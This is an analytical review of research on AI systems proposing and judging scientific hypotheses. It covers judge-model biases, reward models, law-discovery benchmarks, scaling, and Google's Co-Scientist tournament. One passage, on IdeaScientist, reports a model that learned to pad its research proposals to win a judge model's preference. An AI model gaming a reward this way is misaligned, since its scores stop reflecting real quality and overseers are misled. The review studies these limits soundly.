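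The models seldom proposed null hypotheses, which predict that an expected effect will be absent. Here the null hypothesis is the scientist's own prediction, whereas in POPPER it is the claim to be refuted. It is highly testable, since any clear effect would contradict it. Authors proposed one in only 0.8% of papers, and every model did so less often. In 90.6% of the cases where the authors had proposed one, none of the models did. Web access and longer extracts from the paper did not close the gap. Bao and colleagues suspect that this is partly because the training data reflect the publication bias against such findings. Null hypotheses are so rare that closing the gap would change few of a model's proposals, though some of those could be important.

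The researchers measured diversity by converting each hypothesis into a list of numbers representing its meaning and comparing the lists. The 19 models without a built-in reasoning stage tended to propose similar hypotheses for the same paper. The seven reasoning models covered a wider range, with no significant difference in diversity from the human authors. Diversity affects how much selection can help, because the table gives the gains in standard deviations of quality within the batch. If the candidates are nearly alike, that standard deviation is small, and even a perfect judge gains little by choosing among them.

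The scientists preferred hypotheses they thought were more likely to be true. When a scientist rated one hypothesis a point higher than another for probability, willingness to pursue it was 0.31 points higher on average. An extra point for feasibility added 0.13, and an extra point for novelty added 0.12. Scientists also preferred hypotheses that resembled their own, which they rated as more probable and feasible but less novel. Senior scientists were less willing to pursue the machine hypotheses, although they did not rate them as worse. All the scientists knew that AI had written the hypotheses, so some of this reluctance may be a reaction to the source.

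This is nearly the opposite of Popper's preference for improbable theories. Laboratories have good reason to be cautious because failed experiments cost money. But if scientists choose this way, they may still end up running the same familiar experiments when given a larger and more varied batch of hypotheses.

### Biases of judge models

Three judge models rated the same hypotheses on the same scale: Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek R1 and a version of OpenAI's o4-mini that searches the web. No judge's ratings had a correlation above 0.35 with the scientists' ratings on any dimension, though the judge with web search agreed with the scientists most. Scientists gave weak ideas low scores, whereas the judges put almost everything in the upper middle of the nine-point scale. When the researchers encouraged the judges to give extreme scores, the standard deviation of their ratings rose by only 0.33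 points. With so little spread, many hypotheses tie for the top score, and the choice among them is left to chance.

The judges also favoured machine-written hypotheses. DeepSeek R1 gave them an average novelty score of 7.30, compared with 6.20 for the authors' hypotheses. Gemini's averages were 6.67 and 4.36.

All three judges date from 2025, but newer ones have a similar bias. In *On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment*, Sinhahajari, Majumder and Poria (2026) reconstructed the research questions behind 746 computer-science papers. They gave language models the earlier work that each question drew on and asked for five new questions. In 50 cases, two experts and two judge models decided which was less obvious, the paper's question or the best of the five from OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The experts did not know which question was which, and both judge models ran at their highest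 reasoning setting.

| Evaluator | Preferred GPT-5.5's question | Preferred the authors' question | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 14% | 78% | 8% |
| Expert 2 | 38% | 56% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82% | 8% | 10% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 52% | 18% | 30% |

The experts found many of the machine-generated questions narrow and too closely tied to the source papers. Sinhahajari and colleagues suggest that the judges reward wording that sounds like it describes a gap in the literature. This bias was stronger when the judges saw the questions side by side. Across the whole collection, both judges rated GPT-5.5's best question as less obvious than the authors' in 27% of cases when they scored the questions separately, and in 49% when they saw them together.

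The authors' questions came from well-cited papers and had already proved fruitful. That could explain why the experts preferred them, but it makes the model judges' opposite preference harder to defend. *Is this Idea Novel?* (2026) found a related weakness in the models it tested, which mostly gave ideas a 3 or a 4 for novelty and avoided the category "not novel".

### Training a judge on expert preferences

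Bao and colleagues also trained a reward model, a model that scores outputs according to human preferences. They started from Qwen3-14B, an open model with 14 billion parameters, and used pairs of hypotheses that the same scientist had rated. If the model scores two hypotheses s₁ and s₂, they modeled the probability that the scientist prefers the first as 1/(1 + e^(s₂−s₁)). This probability is 50% when the scores are equal and 88% when the first hypothesis leads by two points. Training adjusts the model to maximize the probability of the scientists' actual preferences.

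On new pairs of hypotheses in biology, the reward model agreed with the scientist 69% of the time on novelty, 62% on feasibility and 67% on probability. Three leading general-purpose reward models scored 47% to 55%, about the same as chance. The ordinary judge models scored 53% to 61% when they compared two hypotheses directly, but their choices shifted when the researchers reworded the question without changing its meaning.

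Under the joint-normal assumption, these percentages can be put on the same scale as the table. A judge with correlation r picks the better of two random candidates with probability 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π. This gives 61% for r = 0.35, and an accuracy of 69% corresponds to r = 0.56. A judge trained this way would gain about 60% more from any batch than one with r = 0.35, if the goal is to find what scientists prefer.

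Scientists also disagree with one another. Across 26,731 submissions to 46 conferences, two independent reviewers of the same pair of papers preferred the same one only 61% of the time, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.34. If ratings of hypotheses are equally noisy, even a judge that matched the experts' shared opinion perfectly would correlate with any one expert at only √0.34, or 0.58. The figure of 0.35 may therefore understate how well judge models match that shared opinion, and it doesn't measure how often the shared opinion is right.

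### Ratings before and after the work is done

Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, compared experts' ratings of ideas with ratings of the finished work. They randomly assigned each of 43 researchers an idea for a new way of prompting language models. Human experts had written 19 of the ideas, and an agent based on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written the other 24. The researchers each spent about 100 hours on the experiments and wrote a short paper. Reviewers then rated the papers without knowing whether a human or the agent had proposed the idea. An earlier group of experts had rated the ideas alone. The table gives the average scores out of 10.

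| | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | Machine ideas, before | Machine ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.9 | 4.9 | 5.8 | 4.7 |
| Excitement | 4.4 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 3.9 |
| Effectiveness | 4.8 | 4.8 | 6.0 | 4.1 |
| Overall | 4.6 | 4.0 | 5.4 | 3.4 |

Scores for the machine ideas fell significantly more than scores for the human ones on all four measures. The machine ideas also ended up with lower scores, but with so few projects that difference could be due to chance. Reviewers who saw only the ideas had often assumed that the method would work, while reviewers of the papers could see when it barely beat a simple alternative, and they noticed missing comparisons and high computing costs. In six projects based on machine ideas, the researchers replaced the proposed human evaluation with a cheaper automatic one. Si and colleagues repeated the analysis without those projects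 and reached the same conclusion.

In this study, the ideas with the best ratings did not appear to turn out best, which matters more for selection than the averages do. The correlation between an idea's overall scores before and after was −0.09 for machine ideas and 0.16 for human ones. With only 24 machine ideas, a true correlation as high as 0.3 could easily have produced the −0.09. The machine ideas came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an old model, and newer ones may propose better ideas, but the experts also failed to predict how the human ideas would turn out.

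Suppose, generously, that expert ratings correlate with results at 0.3, and a judge model's scores carry no information about results beyond what they share with those ratings. If the judge correlates with the experts at 0.35, its correlation with results is 0.35 × 0.3, or about 0.1. Using it to pick the best of 1,000 hypotheses would then gain only about a third of a standard deviation, instead of the 1.13 expected if it correlated with results at 0.35.

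### Training a judge on results

A judge trained on outcomes could in principle do better than the experts. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025) describes a test with 1,585 pairs of AI research ideas where experiments had shown which idea worked better. In a check of whether its skill would generalise, the system chose the better idea 63.6% of the time. This corresponds to a correlation of about 0.41 with actual results, by the formula above. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) has since assembled 11,488 such pairs from public rankings of AI methods. Few other fields have comparable records of what worked.

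Citations are available for every field. Tong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, built 720,341 pairs of papers from the same field and period in which one had far more citations than the other. They trained models to predict which one it was from the titles and abstracts. Accuracy rose steadily with more training data, roughly by a fixed amount for each doubling, which means diminishing returns per example. It also rose with model size:

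| Parameters | 1.5 billion | 3 billion | 7 billion | 14 billion | 32 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 61.9% | 72.8% | 76.6% | 79.9% | 81.5% |

The first doubling in model size added 10.9 percentage points, while going from 14 to 32 billion parameters added 1.6. GPT-5.4 reached 81.6% without special training for the task. A newer model with 30 billion parameters reached 82.7% after training and did equally well on papers from the following year.

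These accuracies are much higher than the 69% for expert preferences, but the task was easier. The pairs had clear winners, and the abstracts of finished papers usually state results, which a hypothesis alone lacks. Tong and colleagues also used one of their judges to train a model that proposes ideas. The trained model's ideas beat those of the untrained version in 81.5% of comparisons, but other judge models made the comparisons and nobody tested the ideas.

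*LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences* (2026) instead uses journal prestige as the training signal, and reports that leading models without such training perform close to chance. Judges may do better on complete papers. In *Pre-review to Peer review* (2025), several models' scores for papers tracked citations over five years at least as well as human reviewers' scores did.

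In *HindSight* (2026), Jiang had a language model generate 200 ideas about AI, half of them with the help of papers from before June 2023. Jiang then searched 27,589 later papers for matches and scored each idea by the citations and venue of its best match. Among the ideas generated with papers, those that a judge model rated as more novel tended to score lower (correlation −0.29). The judge may have mistaken grand wording for originality, as Jiang argues. But citations and journal prestige reward ideas that other researchers already like, and an idea that nobody pursued scored zero, so a truly original idea would probably have scored badly too.

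### Does judging improve with more computation?

In 2025, language models were poor at finding errors in scientific papers. *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (Son, Hong and colleagues, 2025) introduced SPOT, a test with 83 papers containing 91 errors that the papers' authors had acknowledged. The best model, OpenAI's o3, found 21.1% of them, and only 6.1% of the errors it reported were on the list. On the study's measure for repeated attempts, o3 found 18.4% of the errors in one attempt and 37.8% in four. If the attempts had been independent and every error equally likely to be found, four attempts would have found 56%, so o3 must have kept missing some of the same errors.

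Newer models do far better. *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* (Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues, 2026) used the 29 errors in equations and proofs from SPOT's mathematics and computer-science papers as a test. Gemini 3.1 Pro found 55.2% of them in a single call. The Paper Assistant Tool, which uses the same model but much more computation, found 89.7%. It divides a paper into segments, gives more computation to the difficult ones and has separate agents check each segment. A final agent combines their reports and searches the web to catch invented references.

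Neither figure is comparable with o3's 21.1%, which covered every kind of error and came from a stricter grader. Comparing 55.2% with 89.7% is fairer because the model and the papers were the same, though the difference is only ten more errors found out of 29. The comparison also ignores false alarms. Jayaram and colleagues explain why these are a problem when a check is simply repeated. If each pass flags ten suspected errors and has a 10% chance of including a real one, someone has to check about a hundred suspected errors from ten passes to find one real error. Their tool is meant to reduce this work, but when they offered it to authors at two conferences, only 56% and 65% of those who answered a survey said that its comments were mostly or entirely factual.

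Giving the judge more computation can improve results more than generating extra candidates. *Scaling Evaluation-Time Compute with Reasoning Models as Evaluators* (2025) compared two ways of using a fixed compute budget on mathematics and coding problems. The first generated 64 answers and had a judge score them without reasoning. The second generated eight and had a judge reason about each answer as a whole and about its individual steps. The second did better by 4.3 to 6.6 percentage points. This fits the selection arithmetic, in which a higher correlation between the judge's scores and the candidates' quality can make up for a much smaller batch.

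Mathematical errors are a favourable case for model judges, because everything needed to find them is in the text. A judge that works longer on a proof can construct a counterexample, as the Paper Assistant Tool did for a paper on Banach spaces. A new drug, however, may fail even if the text of the hypothesis about it contains no flaw. More computation could help a judge of that hypothesis find relevant studies or notice a contradiction with known facts, but it cannot supply a measurement that nobody has made.

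## Do larger and newer models produce better theories?

The main reason to expect further gains is that prediction error has fallen smoothly as developers have used more training compute. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan et al., 2020) compared models whose training compute differed by a factor of more than a million. Error followed a power law with an exponent of about −0.05, so ten times the compute lowered it by about 11%.

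Developers usually report this error as log-perplexity. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), log-perplexity on OpenAI's current test set was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4, and 0.76 for a later model that began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. If the logarithms are natural, perplexity fell from 2.7 for GPT-3.5 to 2.1 for the later model. Pachocki argues that most AI techniques only make use of the intelligence that comes from training a good predictor, and he expects new capabilities to appear at a log-perplexity of around 0.70.

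*The Bitter Lesson*, a 2019 essay by the computer scientist Richard Sutton, argues more broadly that over seventy years of AI research, general methods that exploit growing computing power had beaten methods built on human knowledge of a subject. Chess programs that searched through huge numbers of moves overtook programs modelled on how masters think, and the same happened in Go, speech recognition and computer vision. Robotics may be following the same pattern. *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Anthropic's report that Claude Fable 5.2, a general-purpose model, controlled a simulated two-armed robot better than most systems built for the purpose. If the lesson also holds for science, large general models should overtake specialised programs such as BACON.

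But lower error on text doesn't necessarily mean better theories. Log-perplexity averages a model's error over all tokens, and very few tokens carry a new scientific idea. If one in 10,000 does, and the model's error on those tokens is 5, learning to predict them perfectly would lower the average by only 0.0005. Cotra and Denain estimate that the average for OpenAI's models fell by about 0.022 a year between 2022 and early 2026, so nobody would notice an improvement of that size among the gains on ordinary text. Text also records what people believed at the time. A model trained on astronomy papers from the 1860s could lower its error by learning to attribute Mercury's odd orbit to Vulcan, a planet that doesn't exist.

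Reinforcement learning and longer chains of thought come after pretraining, so they can also improve a model's theories without lowering its prediction error. They may have contributed as much to the 0.76 model's mathematical results as the lower error did. Researchers have to test the theories to find out whether better models write better ones.

### Finding, composing and ranking hypotheses

*ResearchBench* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) splits discovery into three tasks, based on the idea that most hypotheses combine a research background with a few "inspirations" from elsewhere. For example, backpropagation, the standard method for training neural networks, combines earlier work on layered statistical models with the chain rule from calculus. A language model extracted the background, inspirations and main hypothesis from 1,386 papers in 12 disciplines, all published in 2024 or later.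 Experts checked the extractions from 62 of the papers and found no major error in 92% of them.

- *Finding inspirations.* The model sees the titles and abstracts of 75 papers, two or three of which inspired the real hypothesis, and picks three. Random picks would find 4% of the real inspirations.
- *Composing a hypothesis.* The model receives the real inspirations and writes a hypothesis, which earns a score for how many of the key points in the authors' hypothesis it covers.
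- *Ranking hypotheses.* The model compares the authors' hypothesis with each of 15 machine-written alternatives, in both orders.

The twelve models dated from 2024 and early 2025. Three of them were Llama models from Meta, which publishes their sizes.

| | Llama, 1 billion parameters | Llama, 8 billion | Llama, 70 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real inspirations found | 11.9% | 37.9% | 44.9% |
| Composition score | – | 45.7% | 50.9% |
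| Correct rankings | – | 55.7% | 38.1% |

The first eightfold increase in model size added 26 percentage points to the share of inspirations found, and the next, of nearly ninefold, added seven. The best of the twelve models, OpenAI's GPT-4o, found 45.7%. Liu and colleagues conclude that this ability stops improving at around 70 billion parameters, however developers train the model. They attribute the plateau to the training text, which connects ideas within a field far more often than across fields. In a sample of 100 failures, 56 occurred because the model matched the words of a title or abstract and missed the conceptual link.

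The plateau is plausible for models of that generation, but there is little evidence for it, partly because most of the other developers keep their models' sizes secret. The similar scores could also reflect a limit in the test. It marks a model wrong for picking a paper that the original researchers didn't use, even though that paper might have inspired an equally good hypothesis.

Liu and colleagues report that larger and better-trained models are much better at ranking hypotheses. DeepSeek-V3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached 81% and 82%, but within the Llama family the larger model did worse. The 8-billion-parameter model mostly chose by position, which pulls any score towards 50%. In a separate check, its answer changed on 92% of pairs when the order was swapped. The 70-billion-parameter model consistently preferred the wrong hypothesis on 53% of pairs, choosing it in both orders. All the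 wrong hypotheses were machine-written, so this may be the same bias towards machine-written ideas that other judge models have shown.

### Recovering hidden laws

ResearchBench rewards agreement with what scientists actually proposed. Law-discovery benchmarks instead hide an equation and check whether the model finds it. *Model Discovery Agent* (2026) describes NewtonBench, one of the best known, as 324 tasks in 12 areas of physics. NewtonBench uses altered versions of familiar laws so that a model can't just recite them. In one task, gravity weakens with distance to the power of 1.5 instead of 2. The model chooses experiments, sees the results and has to recover the altered equation.

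*Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) introduces SciLaws-Bench, which is built from 118 problems in current research. Each problem comes in two versions. In the first, the model receives real data and proposes an equation, which the researchers test on data they held back. For most error measures, the score is 1 − e/(2e₀), where e is the equation's error and e₀ is the error of the best published formula. An equation as accurate as that formula scores 50%, and one with half the error scores 75%. A judge model separately checks each equation against scientific requirements taken from the source papers.

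In the second version, the researchers add new terms to a published formula and build a simulator that follows the altered formula. The model starts with no data and chooses which measurements to request. It scores 50% for finding the published part of the formula, 75% for also finding most of the added terms, and 100% for the complete formula. The table shows seven of the fourteen models, which all had the same tools and up to 30 turns.

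| Model | Fit to held-back data | Scientific validity | Recovery of hidden law |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 20.6% | 56.0% | 33.5% |
| GPT-5-mini | 40.7% | 77.0% | 44.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 40.1% | 80.9% | 48.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 44.9% | 80.2% | 50.0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 48.9% | 80.8% | 58.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 50.1% | 81.8% | 58.3% |
| GPT-6 | 51.3% | 82.9% | 72.5% |

GPT-6 scored 14 points higher than GPT-5.5 in recovering hidden laws. This gain is larger than it looks because a program that knew the published formulas but discovered nothing would score 50%. GPT-6 gained about one point on the other two measures, which could be chance. GPT-5.6 Sol did worse than GPT-5.5 on all three measures, despite its higher version number.

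An equation's fit was a poor guide to its scientific validity. When two models' equations for the same problem differed in fit, the better-fitting one was also more valid only 54% of the time, barely better than chance. In one nuclear-physics problem, a model's best-fitting formula contained a resonance peak that does not exist. Success on one version of a problem, real or simulated, also did little to predict success on the other. GPT-5.5 beat the published formula on real measurements of atmospheric carbon dioxide, but in the simulated version it recovered only the general trend.

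Huang, Liu and colleagues also scored the equations that models tried and then abandoned. Weaker models had proposed equations as good as those of the leading models but submitted worse ones. Much of a better model's advantage therefore comes from choosing better among its own candidates. The selection arithmetic implies that a smaller model with an accurate external test could recover part of that advantage.

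Work on another benchmark, LLM-SRBench, suggests the same. It rewrites known equations in unfamiliar forms and combines known terms with invented ones, and King notes that even the best systems at first solved only a minority of the problems exactly. Results since then depend heavily on the program around the model. In *RISR* (2026), a 30-billion-parameter model that searched for formulas without numerical help met a 1% error limit on 7.75% of problems. *Coupled Harness–Model Evolution for Scientific Equation Discovery* (2026) reports 41.1% for LLM-SR, a program that combines a language model with evolutionary search, using a 480-billion-parameter Qwen model.

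Those two scores come from different programs and scoring rules, so the gap between them does not measure the effect of model size. *MOT-SR* (2026) makes a cleaner comparison by keeping the 8-billion-parameter Llama model and changing only the program. On one oscillator problem, LLM-SR reached an error of 2.55 × 10⁻⁵ relative to the variation in the data. Adding tools and several objectives to guide the search reduced the error to 1.27 × 10⁻¹⁵. Equation discovery suits such programs unusually well because they can fit constants exactly and check every candidate against the data.

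### Newer models in unfamiliar settings

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small games without instructions. The player has to work out the rules and the goal by acting and watching what happens, which resembles forming hypotheses and testing them. When the ARC Prize Foundation released it in March 2026, people could solve every game and leading AI models scored under 1%. Mowshowitz reports that by November, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% on the standard setup.

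OpenAI's scores are higher but harder to compare. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives 99.9% for that model. MindStudio, a software company, explains that the run used an adapter that preserves the model's reasoning from one step to the next, while the older models on OpenAI's chart ran without it. ARC Prize later tested GPT-6.2 Astra both ways, and it scored 100% with a setup adapted to OpenAI's models and 70.3% with the standard one, so the setup accounted for nearly 30 points. Even the lower score is far above the results from March, and it shows that newer models can infer unfamiliar rules when each test takes one move and the game responds at once. Few scientific theories can be tested that easily. Theoretical physics offers comparable conditions because much of the checking is done on paper, and Mowshowitz reports that Fable 5.2 solved two open problems in that field.

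The research group Epoch AI tested the leading models on tasks its staff do regularly, such as planning research projects, and graded the results by the standard expected of colleagues (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with an average of 65%. In a second round, which Hong (2026) describes in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, none of six models met the standard on any task. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, though the two are roughly level on Epoch AI's index of benchmark scores.

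In the research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to identify the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people. These habits do little harm in ARC-AGI-3, because a player who clings to a wrong first guess soon fails to advance and can see that the guess was wrong. A research plan gives no such feedback until someone carries it out. If the two rounds of tests are comparable, Anthropic's newer model gained 17 points and OpenAI's gained none, so newer models do not improve at a single rate even on one set of tasks.

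### Separating size from everything else

A newer model usually differs from its predecessor in size, training data, algorithms and reinforcement learning at once. Epoch AI found that the best score on its capabilities index has risen almost twice as fast since April 2024 as it did over the two years before. The acceleration coincided with the arrival of reasoning models and a greater emphasis on reinforcement learning.

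Even a randomised experiment cannot separate these causes if it compares only two models. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) randomly assigned participants either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6 and asked them to make a training script run faster. Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result that the others reached in eight. Random assignment makes it likely that the newer model caused the difference, but the two models differ in many ways, any of which could be responsible.

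Anthropic's Kaplan writes that better algorithms, more than model size or compute, have driven most of the growth in capabilities in recent years. Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models, including some that were the most capable of their time, with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, and outsiders have typically overestimated how many were used. Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, partly because finding better algorithms takes many experiments.

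The contributions of compute and algorithms are also hard to separate in principle. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many algorithms help more as training compute grows. In his invented example, a new design makes training 1.1 times as efficient in a run of 10²⁰ operations and four times as efficient in a run of 10²⁵. A developer who moves from the old design at the smaller scale to the new design at the larger one gets the equivalent of 400,000 times the original compute. If the developer scales up first, compute contributes a factor of 100,000 and the algorithm a factor of 4. If the developer changes the algorithm first, the algorithm contributes a factor of only 1.1 and compute about 364,000. Neither order is the correct one, so the share due to algorithms depends on which change is counted first.

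To isolate size, researchers would need a family of models with the same design, the same training text and the same reinforcement learning, differing only in the number of parameters. Each model would attempt the same hidden-law problems several times with the same tools, and the hidden law would decide the score. Two details would affect the answer:

- *Training compute.* If every model reads the same amount of text, the larger ones use more training compute, and the test measures size and compute together. Holding compute constant would mean giving the larger models less text.
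- *Inference compute.* A larger model performs more operations per token. It could win when all models write the same number of tokens and lose when all have the same computing budget, so the researchers should report both.

Testing for a ceiling would take more than three model sizes. A saturating curve has three adjustable constants, so it can often pass exactly through three points even if no ceiling exists. The Llama results on ResearchBench cover only three sizes, and the smallest model comes from a later release than the other two. *Dictionaries, Not Darwin* (2026) describes an equation-finding program run unchanged with two models, Llama-3.1-8B and DeepSeek-V4, but these differ in developer and age as well as size. Tong and colleagues found shrinking gains across five sizes, but their models predicted citations and did not write hypotheses.

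None of these comparisons measured how testability changes with model size. SciLaws-Bench comes closest, because its judge rejects equations that hide a lookup table or contain too many adjustable constants. Such equations could fit almost any data, so they rule out very little. GPT-6 wrote them on 0.8% of problems, GPT-4o-mini on 1.7% and Gemini 3.5 Flash on 9.3%, which suggests no steady trend from weaker to stronger models. The four models in Wang and colleagues' study also differed little in falsifiability. Larger models may write theories that are more often right but no easier to refute.

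### More scale or a different design?

Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026) argue in *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* that scale alone will not produce a system that can run a whole scientific investigation. Their argument covers systems such as The AI Scientist, but only in the natural sciences. They accept that autonomous discovery is more feasible in mathematics, where a proof checker can report an error within seconds.

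One of their examples is the search for solid materials to replace the liquid in lithium batteries. A program can generate candidates that conduct well, but someone first has to decide whether conductivity, durability or ease of manufacture is limiting progress. Published papers seldom mention the recipes that failed or the adjustments that made others work, so a larger model trained on more papers would still lack this knowledge. Developers who train models on human preferences also reward answers that seem familiar to the raters.

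Bisht and colleagues tested whether models converge on the same ideas by giving 12 models from four developers 102 papers in materials science and biology and asking for new hypotheses that would extend each paper. They estimated how many distinct ideas each set of ten hypotheses contained, on a scale where ten identical hypotheses count as one idea and ten unrelated ones count as ten. For the materials papers, ten hypotheses from a single model amounted to 2.9 distinct ideas, and ten from ten different models amounted to only 3.6. For the biology papers, the figures were 2.6 and 3.1.

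The experiment is good evidence that current models produce similar hypotheses, but weak evidence about scale, because it didn't compare different sizes of the same model. It also had no human baseline. Ten scientists who had just read the same paper might propose many of the same hypotheses too, and Bao and colleagues found that reasoning models' hypotheses were about as varied as the authors' own.

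Bisht and colleagues also cite a study by Ríos-García and colleagues of more than 25,000 runs by AI agents in eight scientific domains. The agents ignored evidence in 68% of the runs and revised a belief after a refutation in only 26%. The underlying model accounted for 41.4% of the explained variation in success, and the surrounding program for 1.5%. Bisht and colleagues take this to mean that better programs cannot fix these faults, but the same figures support the case for better models. On LLM-SRBench, by contrast, the program made an enormous difference, probably because an equation-finding program can check every guess against data, while most of science has no such check.

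Proponents of scale argue that longer memory, better retrieval and more accurate tool use will close the gap. Bisht and colleagues agree that these will make systems more capable, but argue that the faults start earlier, with the training data and what training rewards. They expect a larger model trained in the same way to reach the same consensus more fluently. The rise in ARC-AGI-3 scores counts against a strong version of this view, because within eight months newer models became good at revising their guesses about unfamiliar rules. The rise doesn't address the point about unpublished failures, since a game supplies all the evidence a player needs.

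Some of the proposed remedies would themselves use a great deal of compute. Bisht and colleagues want developers to train models against scientific simulators, rewarding a model when the simulated result matches its prediction. Sutton's argument favours this method because it is general and improves with computing power. They also want systems to keep an explicit network of hypotheses and update the probability of each as results arrive, much as the robot scientist Adam did for yeast genes. This second proposal does conflict with Sutton's bitter lesson, which predicts that a large model will eventually learn to track its beliefs better than any structure people design for it.

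## Does more computation on one question produce better hypotheses?

A trained model can work on a question for a few seconds or for several days. For longer runs, developers usually have a program call the model hundreds of times to propose hypotheses, criticise them and write improved versions. If each round improves on the one before, a long run should end with better hypotheses than a short one. Google's Co-Scientist is the best-known attempt to show this.

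### How Co-Scientist works

*Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2026) describes a program in which several agents, all running on Google's Gemini 2.0 models, share a queue of tasks. A scientist starts a run by writing a goal, such as explaining a mechanism behind the nerve disease ALS, and any constraints, such as the laboratory methods available. By default, a hypothesis must fit the goal, be plausible, new and safe, and be testable within those constraints. The program then repeats five steps.

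1. *Generation.* One agent searches the web for papers, summarises them and proposes hypotheses. It also writes imaginary debates between experts that end in a refined hypothesis.
2. *Criticism.* A second agent reviews each hypothesis. A quick review without web search removes the obviously flawed ones, and the rest get a full review with search. A deeper check splits a hypothesis into its assumptions and judges each one separately.
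3. *Pairwise debate.* A third agent compares hypotheses two at a time. For those near the top, it writes out a debate of several turns before choosing a winner. The others get a shorter comparison.
4. *Ranking.* Every result changes the Elo ratings of the two hypotheses. New hypotheses start at 1,200, and they and the current leaders get priority for further matches.
5. *Revision.* A fourth agent writes new hypotheses based on the leaders. It may combine several, simplify one so that it is easier to test, or deliberately move away from them all. The originals stay in the tournament, so a bad revision cannot replace a good hypothesis.

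Another agent summarises recurring criticisms and adds the summary to the other agents' instructions. If the reviewer noticed in nine out of ten reviews that a proposed ALS drug could not pass from the blood into the brain, the summary would prompt it to check this every time. A supervising agent decides how much computation each step gets.

Gottweis and colleagues also tested the reviewing agent with and without web search. It gave already published ideas an average novelty score of 6.1 out of 10 without search and 2.4 with it. Some of the extra computation therefore brings in outside information that longer reasoning alone would not have supplied.

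### The scaling test

To test scaling, Gottweis and colleagues used 203 research goals, most of them biomedical, that people had entered into Co-Scientist by February 2025. They divided each run into ten equal periods and recorded the best Elo rating and the average of the top ten ratings among the hypotheses from each period. Averaged over the 203 goals, both measures rose throughout the run and showed no sign of levelling off.

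They then looked more closely at 15 difficult goals set by seven biomedical experts, entering the experts' own best guesses in the tournament along with answers from five other models. Co-Scientist's hypotheses eventually received higher ratings than all of these. When Co-Scientist revised the experts' guesses, the results ended up with higher ratings than the hypotheses it developed from scratch.

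Two of the other models, OpenAI's o3-mini-high and DeepSeek R1, came close while using far less computation. Both are reasoning models, so better training may produce some of the tournament's gains with less computation.

Experts also rated the answers for 11 of the 15 goals without knowing which system had written them. They compared Co-Scientist with three models and gave it the highest average scores for novelty (3.64 out of 5) and impact (3.09). Its average preference rank, where 1 is best and 4 is worst, was 2.36, narrowly the best of the four. Random ranking would give each system an average of 2.5, and with 11 goals a difference of 0.14 could easily be chance. The comparison also left out o3-mini-high and DeepSeek R1, the two models that had come closest.

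### What a rising Elo rating means

Elo ratings were devised for chess players. *ReviewerToo* (2025), which applies them to reviews of scientific papers, gives the usual formula. If A has rating R_A and B has rating R_B, A's expected share of wins is 1/(1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)). If A leads by 200 points, this is 1/(1 + 10^(−0.5)), or about 76%. After each match, the winner gains points and the loser loses the same number, with larger changes for more surprising results.

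Under this rule, the average rating stays at the starting value however good or bad the hypotheses are. A tournament of only false hypotheses would still have a leader with a high rating, and a rating of 1,400 can reflect different quality in different tournaments. Co-Scientist's rising curve therefore shows that later hypotheses tended to beat earlier ones, but not by how much they improved in any unit that matters to a scientist, and it gives no exponent for returns to scale.

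The second difficulty is that Co-Scientist rates its own hypotheses. The same family of models writes the hypotheses, criticises them and picks the winners, and the reasons for past wins and losses go into the instructions for the next round. The hypotheses could therefore earn higher ratings without becoming more likely to be true. This is a serious possibility because Bao and colleagues found that no judge model's ratings correlated above 0.35 with scientists' ratings.

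Liu, Tao and colleagues (2026) saw something similar in *IdeaScientist* when they trained a model to propose research ideas. They first rewarded it whenever a judge model preferred parts of its proposal to the corresponding parts of a human one. The proposals became longer and more elaborate, and the reward rose to about 0.83 before repeatedly collapsing. A fixed scoring guide gave a steadier reward of around 0.66. Co-Scientist's revising agent also adds detail to fill gaps in the reasoning, and that detail may win matches whether or not the idea is sound. *The Ideation Bottleneck* (2026) found that in a tournament of economics papers judged by models, a paper's rank correlated more strongly with the quality of its execution (0.40) than with the quality of its idea (0.22).

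Gottweis and colleagues checked the Elo ratings against GPQA, a set of hard multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Answers with higher ratings were more often correct, and the top-rated answer was right on 78.4% of the questions. This is good evidence that the ratings partly reflect truth. But the answers to these questions are already known, and a model may have learned the relevant facts in training.

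In another test, closer to open research, they took 200 examples from recent biology preprints and checked whether the system could arrive at the published hypothesis without seeing it. Given one correct and one incorrect proposal, the reviewing agent would score the correct one higher about 52% of the time, where 50% is chance. With the summary of recurring criticisms, this rose to 60%. These figures apply to the reviews, which guide much of the revision, but not to the debates that set the Elo ratings.

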